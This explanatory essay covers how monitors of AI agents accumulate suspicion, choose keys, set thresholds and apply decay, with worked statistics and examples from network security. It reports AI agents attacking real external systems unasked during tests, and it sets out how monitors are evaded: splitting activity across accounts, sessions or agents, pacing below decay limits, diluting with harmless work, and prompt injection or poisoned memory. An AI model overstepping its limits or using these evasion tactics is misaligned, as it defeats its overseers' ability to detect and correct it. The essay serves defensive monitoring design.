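# Choosing What to Attach Suspicion to When Monitoring AI Agents

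## What a record of suspicion is and what it can be attached to

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as reading files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. Companies that sell or use agents also run monitors, which are programs (often language models themselves) that check for misuse by the people instructing the agent and for misbehaviour by the agent itself. Most of what a monitor detects is weak evidence. For example, an agent that opens a password file may be stealing passwords, or it may be fixing the code that reads them. Monitors therefore keep a running total of small signs and act when the total gets high enough.

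A suspicion total could cover everything one person does, everything one agent does, everything that happens to one database, or some other grouping. This choice strongly affects who comes under suspicion. Web hosts and corporate security teams face the same choice, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### One log, filed five ways

Suppose two employees at a small company share one coding agent. Dana uses it early in the week to fix the login page and then to build a sales report. Omar uses it on Thursday and Friday to move the backups to a new server. Each task runs in its own session, meaning one continuous run of the agent with its own context. Over the week, the monitor marks eight events and gives each between one and three points, depending on how bad it looks.

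| No. | Day | User | Task | What the agent did | Capability | Resource | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon | Dana | Login page | Opened a password file that had nothing to do with the bug | Use of credentials | Code repository | 2 |
| 2 | Mon | Dana | Login page | Sent an error report to an unfamiliar web address | Outbound traffic | Code repository | 2 |
| 3 | Tue | Dana | Sales report | Read the whole customer table when a summary would have done | Database queries | Customer database | 2 |
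| 4 | Wed | Dana | Sales report | Uploaded a chart with customer names on it to an outside service | Outbound traffic | Customer database | 3 |
| 5 | Thu | Omar | Backups | Logged in to the database with an administrator password it had found | Use of credentials | Customer database | 2 |
| 6 | Thu | Omar | Backups | Copied a customer table to a temporary folder | Database queries | Customer database | 1 |
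| 7 | Fri | Omar | Backups | Switched off logging on the backup server | Changes to settings | Backup server | 2 |
| 8 | Fri | Omar | Backups | Opened a connection to an unlisted machine | Outbound traffic | Backup server | 2 |

The same sixteen points give these totals:

| Filed by | Totals |
|---|---|
| User | **Dana 9**, Omar 7 |
| Agent | **the coding agent 16** |
| Task | **backups 7**, sales report 5, login page 4 |
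| Capability | **outbound traffic 7**, use of credentials 4, database queries 3, changes to settings 2 |
| Resource | **customer database 8**, code repository 4, backup server 4 |

Dana has the highest suspicion total of any user, but Omar's backup job has the highest of any task, because Dana's total is split between two tasks that each score lower than his. Outbound traffic ranks first among capabilities. Its three events come from both users and all three tasks, so no single user's or task's total would reveal the pattern. The customer database ranks first among resources, and the agent ranks first among agents because it is the only one. If the monitor acts at eight points, it will act on Dana, the agent and the database, but not on Omar or his task.

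Real systems behave the same way. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a web firewall that counts requests and can block senders who make too many. AWS's *Rate-based rule aggregation instances and counts* gives an example with four requests. Counting them by the sender's address gives totals of 3 and 1, counting by type of request gives 2 and 2, and counting by address and type together gives 1, 2 and 1. AWS calls the attribute used to group the requests an "aggregation key".

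### The parts of a record

*Evidence* is any observation that makes misbehaviour more likely, such as a classifier's score or an odd tool call, even if it proves nothing. A *suspicion record* is the running total of evidence about one thing, and that thing is the record's *key*. A key can be a person, such as Dana, or something else, such as the agent, the backup job, outbound traffic or the customer database. Keys differ in *granularity*, the amount of activity that one key covers, from fine (a session) to coarse (an organisation). The *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the monitor acts. A sensible level depends on the key, because a coarse key's record accumulates evidence faster than a fine key's.

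*Decay* is the rate at which old evidence loses weight. It can change the answer as much as the key can. If the monitor in the example counts only the last three days, Dana has 3 points left on Friday evening and Omar still has 7.

Splunk, which makes software for corporate security teams, sells a working version of this. Its detection rules record small "intermediate findings" against an entity, which can be a user or a device. Another rule adds up their scores over a time window and sends a case to analysts once the total passes a threshold. The total falls as old findings leave the window. An administrator who has dealt with an infected laptop that scores 180 can also cancel the score by hand with an entry of minus 180. Splunk notes that if the original findings leave the window before the correction does, the laptop's score stays at minus 180 until the correction leaves too. During that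 time, it would presumably take much more suspicious activity than usual to trigger a case.

A *false positive* is an alert about harmless activity, and monitors produce many of them. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (Graham, Kukla and colleagues, 2021) uses alerts from a company that monitored its staff for data theft and similar misconduct. The company had a little over 15,000 users and collected nearly 900,000 alerts in 27 months. Even after the researchers removed the obvious errors, more than 13,500 users had set off at least one alert. When so many users have a suspicion record, having one is very weak evidence of misconduct, so a monitor has to distinguish between users by how the evidence in their records adds up.

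### Where a suspicious event comes from

Event 4, the upload of customer names, has at least four possible explanations. Each one makes a different record the right home for it.

If Dana wants the names, the event belongs on a record with everything else Dana does, in any session and with any agent. People do misuse agents in this way. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to trace agents back to the accounts behind them, cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. Careless use probably belongs on the same record as malicious use. Another of the study's examples is a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to somebody else's service. Its owner means no harm but is the person who can fix it.

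The agent may also have acted unasked, because of a disposition the model picked up in training. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its Claude models broke into real external systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. No malicious user was involved, so a record about users would not have identified the source of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar accident in July 2026. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent targeted real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to its statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried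 attacks*. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports no known harm. Filing the actions by run gives ten short records with about two actions in each, while filing them by model puts 17 in a single record, where the pattern is much easier to see. Judging how prone the model is to such actions also requires the number of runs it had. In the invented log, events 1 and 5 may reflect a similar disposition, since the agent took passwords unasked while working for both users.

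An outsider may also have steered the agent. In *prompt injection*, the outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Perhaps a spreadsheet that Dana supplied contained a line ordering the agent to post its charts to an outside address. Chocron and colleagues still hold the operator's account responsible for the session but treat the outsider as the proximate cause. The evidence is then most useful when attached to the spreadsheet and its source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment on poisoned shared memory, a store of notes that several agents read, in which the poisoning was mistaken for misalignment of the model. According to the survey, operators who make that mistake may retrain a model when they should quarantine the memory. They may also blame a user's instruction when untrusted data from a tool was the cause.

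Finally, the upload may have been harmless and the detector wrong. Suppose the company moved to a new file host over the weekend and nobody updated the monitor. If that explains all the outbound traffic, events 2, 4 and 8 no longer count, which leaves Dana with 4 points and Omar with 5. Graham and colleagues found errors of this kind on a large scale. One week brought 140,000 alerts, which an analyst attributed to problems setting up the rules. A single pseudo-account had triggered the same alert more than 100,000 times, so a ranking by user would have made it the most dangerous insider in the company. Newer systems have this problem too. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers who build on the company's models, warns that the safeguards are still being calibrated and may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Keeping a total for each detection rule would help expose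 such faults more directly than any evidence about users.

The main argument for entering one event on several records at once is that the monitor has to file the event before anyone knows which explanation is true.

### Accounts, people, instances and models

Even a well-chosen key may not correspond to what its designers had in mind. "User", for example, nearly always means an account. Graham and colleagues note in their glossary that one person can have several accounts and several people can share one, though inside a company people and accounts usually match.

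An AI provider's customer accounts can be a very poor match for the actors behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by Chinese AI laboratories to train their own models on Claude's answers. The laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A single prompt could look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it across hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the campaign.

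Sometimes an identifier covers less than its name suggests. OpenAI asks businesses that build on its models to send a *safety identifier*, a stable code that marks which end user made a request. If a visitor has not logged in, OpenAI lets the business send a session ID instead. A record that appears to track a user may then cover only a single visit.

"Agent" is also ambiguous. A model is a set of trained weights, and an *agent instance* is one running copy of it with its own instructions, tools and memory. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant app that offers to speed up its owner's slow internet connection. Once the owner taps "Yes", it makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents, and one of them gets into a defence contractor's network. The paper asks whether the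 assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and finds no easy answer. For a monitor, the answer depends on what explains the suspicious behaviour. A disposition from training may appear in every instance of the model, while a poisoned memory affects only the instances that read it.

Instances also change over time. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory can change while its identity and credentials stay the same. The paper therefore distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current system. Genuine evidence from last month can concern an agent that has since changed so much that it is effectively a different one.

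In practice, a monitor can also use only the keys it can see. As Chocron and colleagues explain, the company that hosts a model sees the calls to it, each with an account and a session, but not the agent's tools or its actions in the world. The victim sees the actions but not the account. During a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face saw the attack arrive while OpenAI separately noticed an anomaly in one of its own evaluations. Nobody connected the two until the investigations came together. In the invented company, the AI provider could easily keep a record on the account but might well have no reliable record on the customer database.

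### What is counted and what is restricted

The key determines where evidence accumulates. The monitor's owner then decides separately what to restrict, which is the *sanction*. For example, when the suspicion recorded against the customer database passes its threshold, the company might require a manager's approval for every query, or remove the agent's access but keep the staff's.

Web firewalls make the separation explicit in their settings. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting parameters* lists one setting for which requests to count, another for the characteristic to count them by, and others for the limit, the action and its duration. The action can range from logging a request to blocking it.

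OpenAI's rules for developers show that a penalty can cover much more than the activity that raised suspicion. Under its general safety checks, OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. If a business sends safety identifiers for its users, OpenAI can block only the end user concerned. Under the cybersecurity checks, evidence from one capability can lead to the temporary loss of certain models. This affects one user if the business identifies its users, and possibly everyone if it does not, including colleagues who used those models only for unrelated work.

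Microsoft keeps a risk record for each AI agent in its identity service. An administrator can clear a false positive, disable the agent, or set a policy that blocks risky agents from resources or from other agents. One listed reason for flagging an agent is that it signed in on behalf of a risky user, so suspicion about a person carries over to the agent acting for them. That may well be right if a thief has the user's password, but it also means a false alarm about the user can get the agent flagged.

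Sanctions can be gradual. In Shajari's example, a trading agent with evidence against it can be limited to smaller positions, to trades that a human approves, or to giving recommendations, rather than losing all its authority. This has been tested so far only with a simulated broker. Gradual sanctions still matter when choosing what to attach suspicion to, because a broad record does much less damage if it triggers only a request for approval.

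### Two ways to choose badly

A record that covers too much casts suspicion on innocent activity. The shared agent has the highest score in the log, at 16 points, and switching it off would stop Dana's work on the login page because of what happened during Omar's backups. Cloudflare describes a similar problem with one of its counting methods, which recognises visitors by a cookie. Visitors who refuse cookies all share a single counter, so on a busy shared network innocent people can use up each other's allowance.

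A record that covers too little allows *splitting*, in which a wrongdoer divides the activity among several keys so that no single record reaches its threshold. If Omar had opened a new session for each step of the backup job, none of those sessions would have scored above 2. In the extreme case, a key that is unique to each request never reaches any limit, which AWS gives as a reason a customer's firewall may block nobody. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used splitting to build an attack in which one model held the harmful goal and gave pieces of it, disguised as ordinary engineering, to other agents that never saw the whole. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's context at a time, caught it only a fifth as often as earlier attacks.

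Arbel and colleagues, who write about legal liability, illustrate both errors with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did is unjust and does not deter Betty. But if the twins share every goal and neither minds which of them achieves it, treating them as two people lets one take the punishment while the other keeps pursuing those goals. Whether to treat the twins as one or two depends on what they care about, which an outside observer may not be able to know.

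A coarse key does not prevent all splitting either. The agent's record in the log combines Dana and Omar, who may have nothing to do with each other, and it still would not include what either of them did after switching to a second agent.

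## How pooling and splitting change what a record detects

The points in Dana and Omar's log were guesses. A better score is based on how much more likely an event is under misbehaviour than under harmless work. Suppose past cases show that agents open a password file they don't need in 30% of tasks that involve misbehaviour and in 10% of harmless tasks. Opening the file is then three times as likely under misbehaviour, so the monitor adds the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, to the suspicion record. Agents leave such files alone slightly more often in harmless tasks (90% against 70%), so the monitor subtracts about 0.25 when they do. An alarm sounds when the record's sum reaches a threshold, *h*.

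Logarithms let the monitor add instead of multiply. Two unrelated signs that are each three times as likely under misbehaviour are together nine times as likely, and the log of 9 is twice the log of 3. The examples below all use *h* = 10, where the combined evidence is about 22,000 times as likely under misbehaviour. The odds of guilt are usually far lower because they also depend on the base rate, the share of monitored cases that are harmful.

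Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced this kind of test for evidence that arrives piece by piece. The test has an upper and a lower limit, and if the sum falls to the lower one, the tester accepts the harmless explanation and stops. A monitor can't stop, because a user who has behaved well for a year may start misbehaving tomorrow. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a version that suits monitoring, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in which the sum never falls below zero. Without that floor, 100 clean tasks would leave Dana's record at minus 25, and Dana could then misbehave for a long time before the record reached 10. Splunk's laptop, stuck at minus 180 after a manual correction, had the same problem.

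According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), a survey of these methods, a harmless record goes through at least e^*h* events, on average, before CUSUM raises a false alarm. For *h* = 10, that is about 22,000 tasks, so a company with 1,000 records that each gain one task a day would average at most one false alarm about every 22 days.

Detection is faster when the signs are better. In the password example, most of a misbehaving agent's tasks look clean, so it gains only about 0.15 per task on average and needs about 65 tasks to reach 10. The signs were much better in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004), which applied Wald's test to port scanners, computers that try one address after another on a network in search of machines to attack. Scanners mostly guess, so most of their connections fail,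 and the test could usually identify one after four or five attempts. It kept a separate record for each remote address. The paper lists the "granularity of identity" among the difficulties of the problem and leaves scans from several addresses out of scope.

### Splitting

Suppose a wrongdoer's activity produces 24 points of evidence, and an alarm sounds when a record reaches the threshold *h* = 10. A single record of all the activity would set off the alarm, but if the wrongdoer divides the activity equally among three accounts with separate records, each record reaches only 8 and no alarm sounds. In general, *n* records can hold almost *n* × *h* points in total without an alarm. With 100 accounts, that is nearly 1,000 points.

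Attackers were splitting their activity across many addresses long before AI agents. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts from 138 unique addresses in 32 hours. The attackers worked through usernames from "aaa" upwards in near-perfect synchrony. Because they averaged fewer than two attempts per address, they stayed under the limits at which common tools ban a sender.

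Those limits can't be very low, because ordinary people forget their passwords. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) looked at how often legitimate users fail before logging in, and set a cautious limit of 20 failures on one server within an hour. An attacker with 138 addresses could make 19 guesses an hour from each, or 2,622 in total, without reaching that limit.

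Javed and Paxson pooled the evidence in one record for the whole site. They counted the failures in each successive batch of login attempts and ran a CUSUM on the counts. In eight years of logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, they found dozens of distributed attacks, one of which lasted about a month and a half. A detector that kept a record per address would have missed them all. But the site's record shows only that an attack is under way, so they needed a second step, which used each address's past behaviour and its similarity to the others to work out which addresses had taken part. A company that pools evidence from all its agents would need a similar second step before it could act against anyone in particular.

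Sometimes the sender's identity is useless and only the target can serve as a key. In a carpet-bombing attack, the attacker floods a whole block of internet addresses but sends each one only a few packets, usually under forged sender addresses. *SweepSketch* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a CUSUM for each block of target addresses and another for the larger block around it. The detector scored 0.991 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Methods that used senders as the key scored at most 0.049 on the same traffic.

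The *n* × *h* bound is a limited guide to real attacks because it describes a fixed amount of misbehaviour, and a wrongdoer who carries on will eventually fill every record. In the password example, one account allows about 65 tasks before the first alarm, and three would allow somewhat under 195. That may be enough for a wrongdoer who needs only 100 tasks, or who abandons each account before it triggers an alarm.

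The bound also assumes that the evidence is still there after the split. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes attackers who break a harmful goal into pieces that look innocent on their own, as in the attack that Brown and colleagues built. Three such sessions might each score zero, so their sum would also be zero. Isak and Dressman's system therefore gathers the relevant pieces from all of a user's sessions and gives them to a detector to examine together. The key still matters because it determines which pieces reach the detector, but the detector doesn't simply add up their scores.

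### Decay

Old evidence has to lose weight, or every long-standing customer would end up under suspicion. If a record keeps a fraction *d* of its total from one day to the next and gains *r* points a day, its daily totals are *r*, *r* + *dr*, *r* + *dr* + *d*²*r* and so on, approaching *r*/(1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 4.9, the total rises from 4.9 to 7.35, 8.6 and 9.2, and never exceeds 9.8. The wrongdoer therefore never sets off the alarm at 10, despite producing 147 points of evidence in a month.

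A wrongdoer can safely add points at any steady rate below *h*(1 − *d*), here 5 points a day. Splitting multiplies this limit too, so three accounts could add almost 15 points a day indefinitely. Slower decay lowers the limit to 1 point a day if the record keeps 90% each day, but a false alert against an innocent user then takes about a week to lose half its weight instead of a day.

Engineers limit traffic on computer networks with a similar scheme called the leaky bucket. Each request adds water to a bucket that leaks at a constant rate, and the system delays or refuses requests that would make it overflow. A bucket that holds 10 units and leaks 5 a day tolerates a burst of at most 10, or a long-run average of at most 5 a day. The bucket loses a fixed amount over time, while the decaying record loses a fixed share of its total. If activity added 4.9 points a day, the bucket would empty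 completely before the next day's activity.

CUSUM also works like a leaky bucket, except that it drains with harmless events instead of time, so an account that goes quiet for a month keeps its total. In the password example, each clean task lowers the total by 0.25, to a minimum of zero. A wrongdoer can therefore lower it only by doing innocent work, and five clean tasks more than cancel one look at a password file.

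Evidence from security work favours long memories. Jung and colleagues describe an early monitor that flagged any computer contacting more than 15 others within a set time window, and point out that attackers who knew the window could scan more slowly. Munson, Kichen and colleagues (2019), in *Reframing Threat Detection*, describe a commercial product that adds up each machine's activity over periods as long as a month. They argue that slow campaigns are hard to see in an hour or a day but become steadily more obvious in monthly totals, which also smooth out random spikes. The drawback is that analysts learn the day of an incident, not the minute, and may learn it a day late. The paper comes from the company that sells the product, and its argument is based on the product's design. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) gives a similar reason for using CUSUM on AI agents.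 When an agent goes wrong gradually, each step looks normal given the one before, and a short-memory score never reaches its threshold.

A record that never decays can leave a system certified as reliable after it starts failing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) certifies a system of agents once accumulated evidence of its reliability reaches a threshold, and the certificate is then permanent. In one check, a certified system kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures. The mathematics was sound, because the guarantee concerned only whether the evidence had ever reached the threshold. But a monitor has to decide how to respond to the system's current behavior, so a permanent mark of either trust or suspicion is of little use.

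### False alerts pile up on coarse keys

Now suppose that nobody is misbehaving. The monitor examines each task separately and raises a false alert on 1% of them. A user with 50 unrelated tasks has a 60.5% chance (0.99^50) of triggering no alerts, so flagging users after one alert would wrongly flag 39.5% of them. Requiring two alerts lowers that to about 9%.

| Harmless tasks on the record | Flagged after one alert | After two alerts | After three alerts |
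|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – | – |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 59.5% | 32.3% |

Fifty harmless tasks produce half a false alert on average, whether the monitor files them under task keys or a user key. With a user key, though, each alert casts doubt on all fifty tasks instead of one. A rule that counts alerts also has to adjust for the amount of activity, or it will mostly flag the busiest users.

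Waiting for more alerts also makes a single harmful task easier to miss. Suppose one of a user's 50 tasks is harmful and the monitor has a 50% chance of noticing it. On a record for that task alone, the monitor flags harmful tasks half the time and harmless ones 1% of the time. On a user record with the two-alert rule, it flags this user about 24% of the time, against 9% for an innocent user. With the one-alert rule, the figures are 69% and 39.5%. Both user records separate the guilty from the innocent much less well than the task record does, because with only one harmful task, pooling adds no further evidence of harm.

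### Dilution

The outcome is different when several of the pooled settings are bad. Suppose a monitor adds up one score from each of *m* settings, which might be sessions, and *b* of them involve misbehaviour. Each bad setting raises its score by an average of *δ*, so the sum rises by *bδ*. Each score also varies at random, with a standard deviation of *σ*. Independent variations partly cancel, and the sum's standard deviation is *σ*√*m*. The signal-to-noise ratio of the pooled record is therefore

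*bδ* / (*σ*√*m*).

Suppose *δ* equals *σ*, so that one bad session barely stands out from the noise, and four sessions are bad. A record of just those four has a ratio of 4/√4 = 2.0, while a record that also includes 96 harmless sessions has a ratio of 4/√100 = 0.4. If the noise follows a bell curve and the monitor sets each threshold two standard deviations above the harmless average, about 2% of harmless records will cross it. The monitor catches the wrongdoer half the time with the narrow record and about 5% of the time with the broad one, hardly above its false-alarm rate.

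So pooling helps only when the key gathers the right events, though it tolerates some error. A single bad session has a ratio of 1, and a pooled record has a higher ratio when *b* is larger than √*m*. Four bad sessions can share a record with up to 11 harmless ones and still give a clearer signal than any one of the four would alone.

Watson, Septier and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series*, found much the same in simulations of ten sensors. They compared adding up all the sensors' CUSUMs with watching only the highest, with both methods set to the same false alarm rate. Watching the highest detected the signal faster when it reached one or two sensors, and adding was faster when it reached three or more. The rough rule puts the crossover at the square root of ten, about 3.2, which is close. The rule probably errs slightly against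 pooling, since a monitor that watches ten records separately has ten chances of a false alarm and must raise its threshold to compensate.

Other work on sensors shows the same trade-off. *Asymptotically Optimal Quickest Change Detection In Multistream Data* (2018) notes that a separate alarm on every data stream performs poorly when many streams change, and *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) notes that a plain sum across streams is slow to detect a change in only a few. Some methods compromise by adding only the higher of the streams' totals. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) describes one that adds a fixed number of the highest totals, and Watson and colleagues add only those reasonably close to the highest. These methods should suit a monitor that suspects a few of a user's sessions without knowing which, but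 they will do less against someone who has split the work so finely that no session stands out.

A monitor could also try every possible group of sessions. Halme and Koivunen describe a procedure of this kind, in which the threshold rises to allow for the number of groups tried. If the monitor treats all the groups alike, the threshold rises by the natural log of their number. For 1,000 candidate groups it goes from 10 to about 17, a fairly modest increase. But 100 sessions can form about 10^30 groups, and trying them all would raise the threshold to 79 and require far too much computation. Choosing a key amounts to picking a few of those groups in advance, in the hope that misbehaviour will fall mostly inside one of them.

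Besides adding noise, harmless work counts as evidence of innocence in a log-likelihood record, so a wrongdoer can use it to offset evidence of misconduct. In Yan and colleagues' detector, a packet to an address not yet seen in the current few seconds generally adds 38 points, and a repeat subtracts 26. The sum climbs only if more than about 41% of packets go to new addresses. An attacker can stay below that share by sending a burst to each address before moving to the next. The researchers assumed that attackers would know the design, and added a second test based on traffic volume. In the password example, the break-even point is about 19% of tasks, so a user who mixes enough ordinary work into the same record could go on misbehaving for a very long time.

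### Evidence with a common cause

All of these calculations assume that, once we know whether misbehaviour is going on, one event doesn't change how likely another is. Adding scores is correct only if that holds, and for real alerts it often doesn't. In the invented company's week, one change of file host could have explained all the suspicious outbound traffic. If each upload to the new host scores 1.1, ten of them score 11 and set off the alarm, even though ten uploads to the same host are barely more suspicious than one.

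Suppose the 1% chance of a false alert in the table came entirely from faults that affect all 50 of a user's tasks at once. The one-alert rule would then flag 1% of innocent users instead of 39.5%. But raising the threshold, the usual way to reduce false alarms, would barely help, because two-alert and ten-alert rules would also flag 1%. If alerts were independent, a ten-alert rule would flag fewer than one innocent user in a billion.

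Shared noise also makes dilution worse. If the scores of any two sessions have a correlation of 0.1, the ratio for 100 pooled sessions falls from 0.4 to 0.12, while the ratio for the four bad sessions alone falls only from 2.0 to about 1.75. Even when every session is bad, the ratio levels off at about 3.2 as the monitor pools more of them, instead of growing without limit.

Correlations like these are likely in AI monitoring. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites evidence that language models' errors are correlated, and many monitors are themselves language models, so two monitors may well misread the same harmless action in the same way. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes the extreme case, in which outcomes have exactly the right average failure rate but are perfectly dependent, and shows that this breaks the guarantee against false certificates. Javed and Paxson found a milder form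 with human users. They modelled failed logins with a distribution in which the failure rate varies from batch to batch, which allows for more bad batches than independent mistakes would produce.

The standard remedy is to score each event in light of what is already on the record, so that a tenth upload to the same host adds almost nothing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests framing language model monitoring this way, and *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) implements the approach for agents. The system takes the scores a checking program gives each step of a run, and learns from past runs how likely the whole sequence of scores is when the agent succeeds and when it fails. With exact likelihoods, the chance that a successful run would ever reach *h* = 10 is at most 1 in 22,000, however the steps depend on each other. The researchers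 had to estimate the likelihoods, so they set the threshold using a separate batch of past runs. A few hundred labelled runs were enough, and the method controlled false alarms better than the alternatives they tried across six datasets and three agents.

Those runs were easy to label because each answer was either right or wrong. A monitor that pools a user's sessions over several months would need whole histories of users known to have misbehaved, which are much harder to get. The next user who misbehaves may also not act like any of them.

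## Attaching suspicion to the user or the organisation

The most familiar arrangement is to keep one suspicion record per user. Someone who wants to misuse an agent can open a new session, start a second agent or rename the task within seconds, but the same person is behind all of it. In the invented company's log, neither of Dana's tasks reached eight points, but Dana's user record reached nine. If Dana was collecting customer names, the user record was the only one that held all four of those events and no others.

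### The case for following people

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mostly about threats of violence in ChatGPT, makes a similar argument. A message can look harmless alone but worrying next to others, including messages from other conversations. For example, a user might ask an ordinary question about a politician's travel plans in one conversation and an ordinary question about rifles in another. Separate records for each conversation would not connect the two. When OpenAI's automated systems flag an account or a conversation, trained reviewers therefore also look at relevant behaviour over time.

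People also respond to penalties, and losing every account may hurt a wrongdoer much more than losing one session. After a serious violation, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. If it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police, who need a person to look for. These measures depend on recognising the same person twice, which can be hard. Campaigns to copy a model's abilities, for example, often use networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

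Investigators can also attach suspicion to the actor behind an account. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) gives its own designations, such as "Generative Threat Group", to actors Anthropic observes abusing AI. Such a record covers whoever seems to be responsible, and investigators can add accounts to it as they find them.

Finally, a person can dispute a flag with information the monitor has no access to, such as a contract to test the server they were flagged for probing. OpenAI puts an appeal link in the emails that warn users about their accounts. Clicking the thumbs-down button under a response is much less useful, since OpenAI says this feedback doesn't immediately remove checks on an account. Users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake have to send support the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

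### OpenAI's rules for businesses

OpenAI also sells its models to businesses that build them into their own products. One customer organisation may then serve thousands of end users, and OpenAI has rules for acting against either the organisation or individual users.

If OpenAI's classifier repeatedly scores an organisation's requests to GPT-5 or later models as high-risk, the organisation gets an error and a warning email. It then usually has seven days to stop sending such requests before it loses access.

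The warning email probably makes later evidence more informative. Before it arrives, the requests might come from one bad customer, a stolen password or a badly designed agent, and the business may not know about them. A business that has had a week's notice and changed nothing is either unable or unwilling to control its users, and either is a good reason to restrict it.

The rules are less clear about how a customer's request volume is treated. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a high score to one harmless request in 100,000. A business that sends 1,000 requests a day will get a false high score about every 100 days, but one that sends a million a day will get about 70 a week. OpenAI's published rules don't specify how many times counts as "repeatedly" and don't mention any adjustment for volume. Without an adjustment, a large, innocent business could stay above the limit permanently.

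For end users, the mildest step is a delay, in which OpenAI runs more checks before releasing an answer or stopping the request. If OpenAI has high confidence that a user violated its policies, it blocks that user completely. One confident finding may therefore be enough to cut off an individual, whereas cutting off an organisation takes repeated high scores. That seems sensible, because an organisation's record fills up much faster and many more people lose access when OpenAI acts on it.

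### What safety identifiers change

OpenAI can block one end user only if it can tell that user from the others. A business can make this possible by sending a safety identifier with each request, though it doesn't have to. OpenAI recommends creating the identifier by hashing the person's username or email address, which means converting it into a code that is the same each time but doesn't reveal the original.

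Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, a business that sends none risks a temporary suspension of the whole organisation. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. (Cybersecurity has its own limits, separate from those for biology and chemistry.)

According to OpenAI, identifiers "do not carry over between APIs or sessions". An API is a channel through which a business's software sends requests, and OpenAI has a separate one for live sessions. A business that already identifies Dana in text requests must therefore send Dana's code again each time it opens a live session. Otherwise, OpenAI receives those requests with no end user attached. A block on a user still lasts beyond one session, because it applies to all future GPT-5 requests that carry the same code.

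The codes come from the business, so they are only as reliable as its knowledge of its users. A careless business may give a blocked user a new code after the user signs up with another email address. A dishonest one could invent a user for every request, so that OpenAI would block only fictitious users. OpenAI asks businesses to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, and reminds them that repeated violations can still lead to the whole organisation losing access. These weaknesses are a good reason to keep both records. The user record lets OpenAI spare innocent customers, and the organisation record still grows when the business divides its traffic among fictitious users.

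Even an honest business's codes usually cover only its own product. If Dana uses two companies' apps and each makes a code from its own customer number, OpenAI sees two users. Dana may also use models from several providers. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to different AI companies. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway forwards the same code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and keeps it attached if a request moves from one provider to another. But each provider sees only the requests that reach it, so if someone alternates among three providers, each has only part of the evidence.

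Blocks on individuals can also be harder to undo than suspensions of organisations. An organisation that OpenAI has suspended under the cybersecurity rules can contact support if it needs access back before a seven-day period ends. Under the general rules, OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier. If the block was a mistake, the business could presumably get around it only by giving the person a new identifier, which it must not do for a real wrongdoer. So the argument that people can appeal is weaker for the customers of other businesses than for people with their own ChatGPT accounts.

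### Adding up cash

American banks face a similar problem with cash. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer could avoid a report by making several smaller deposits. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires banks to treat several transactions as one if they know that the transactions are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000, either paid in or taken out, in one business day. Transactions at all of a bank's domestic branches count together. Deposits made at night, at a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day, so three deposits of $4,000 each, made on Friday night, Sunday and Monday morning, total $12,000 for Monday.

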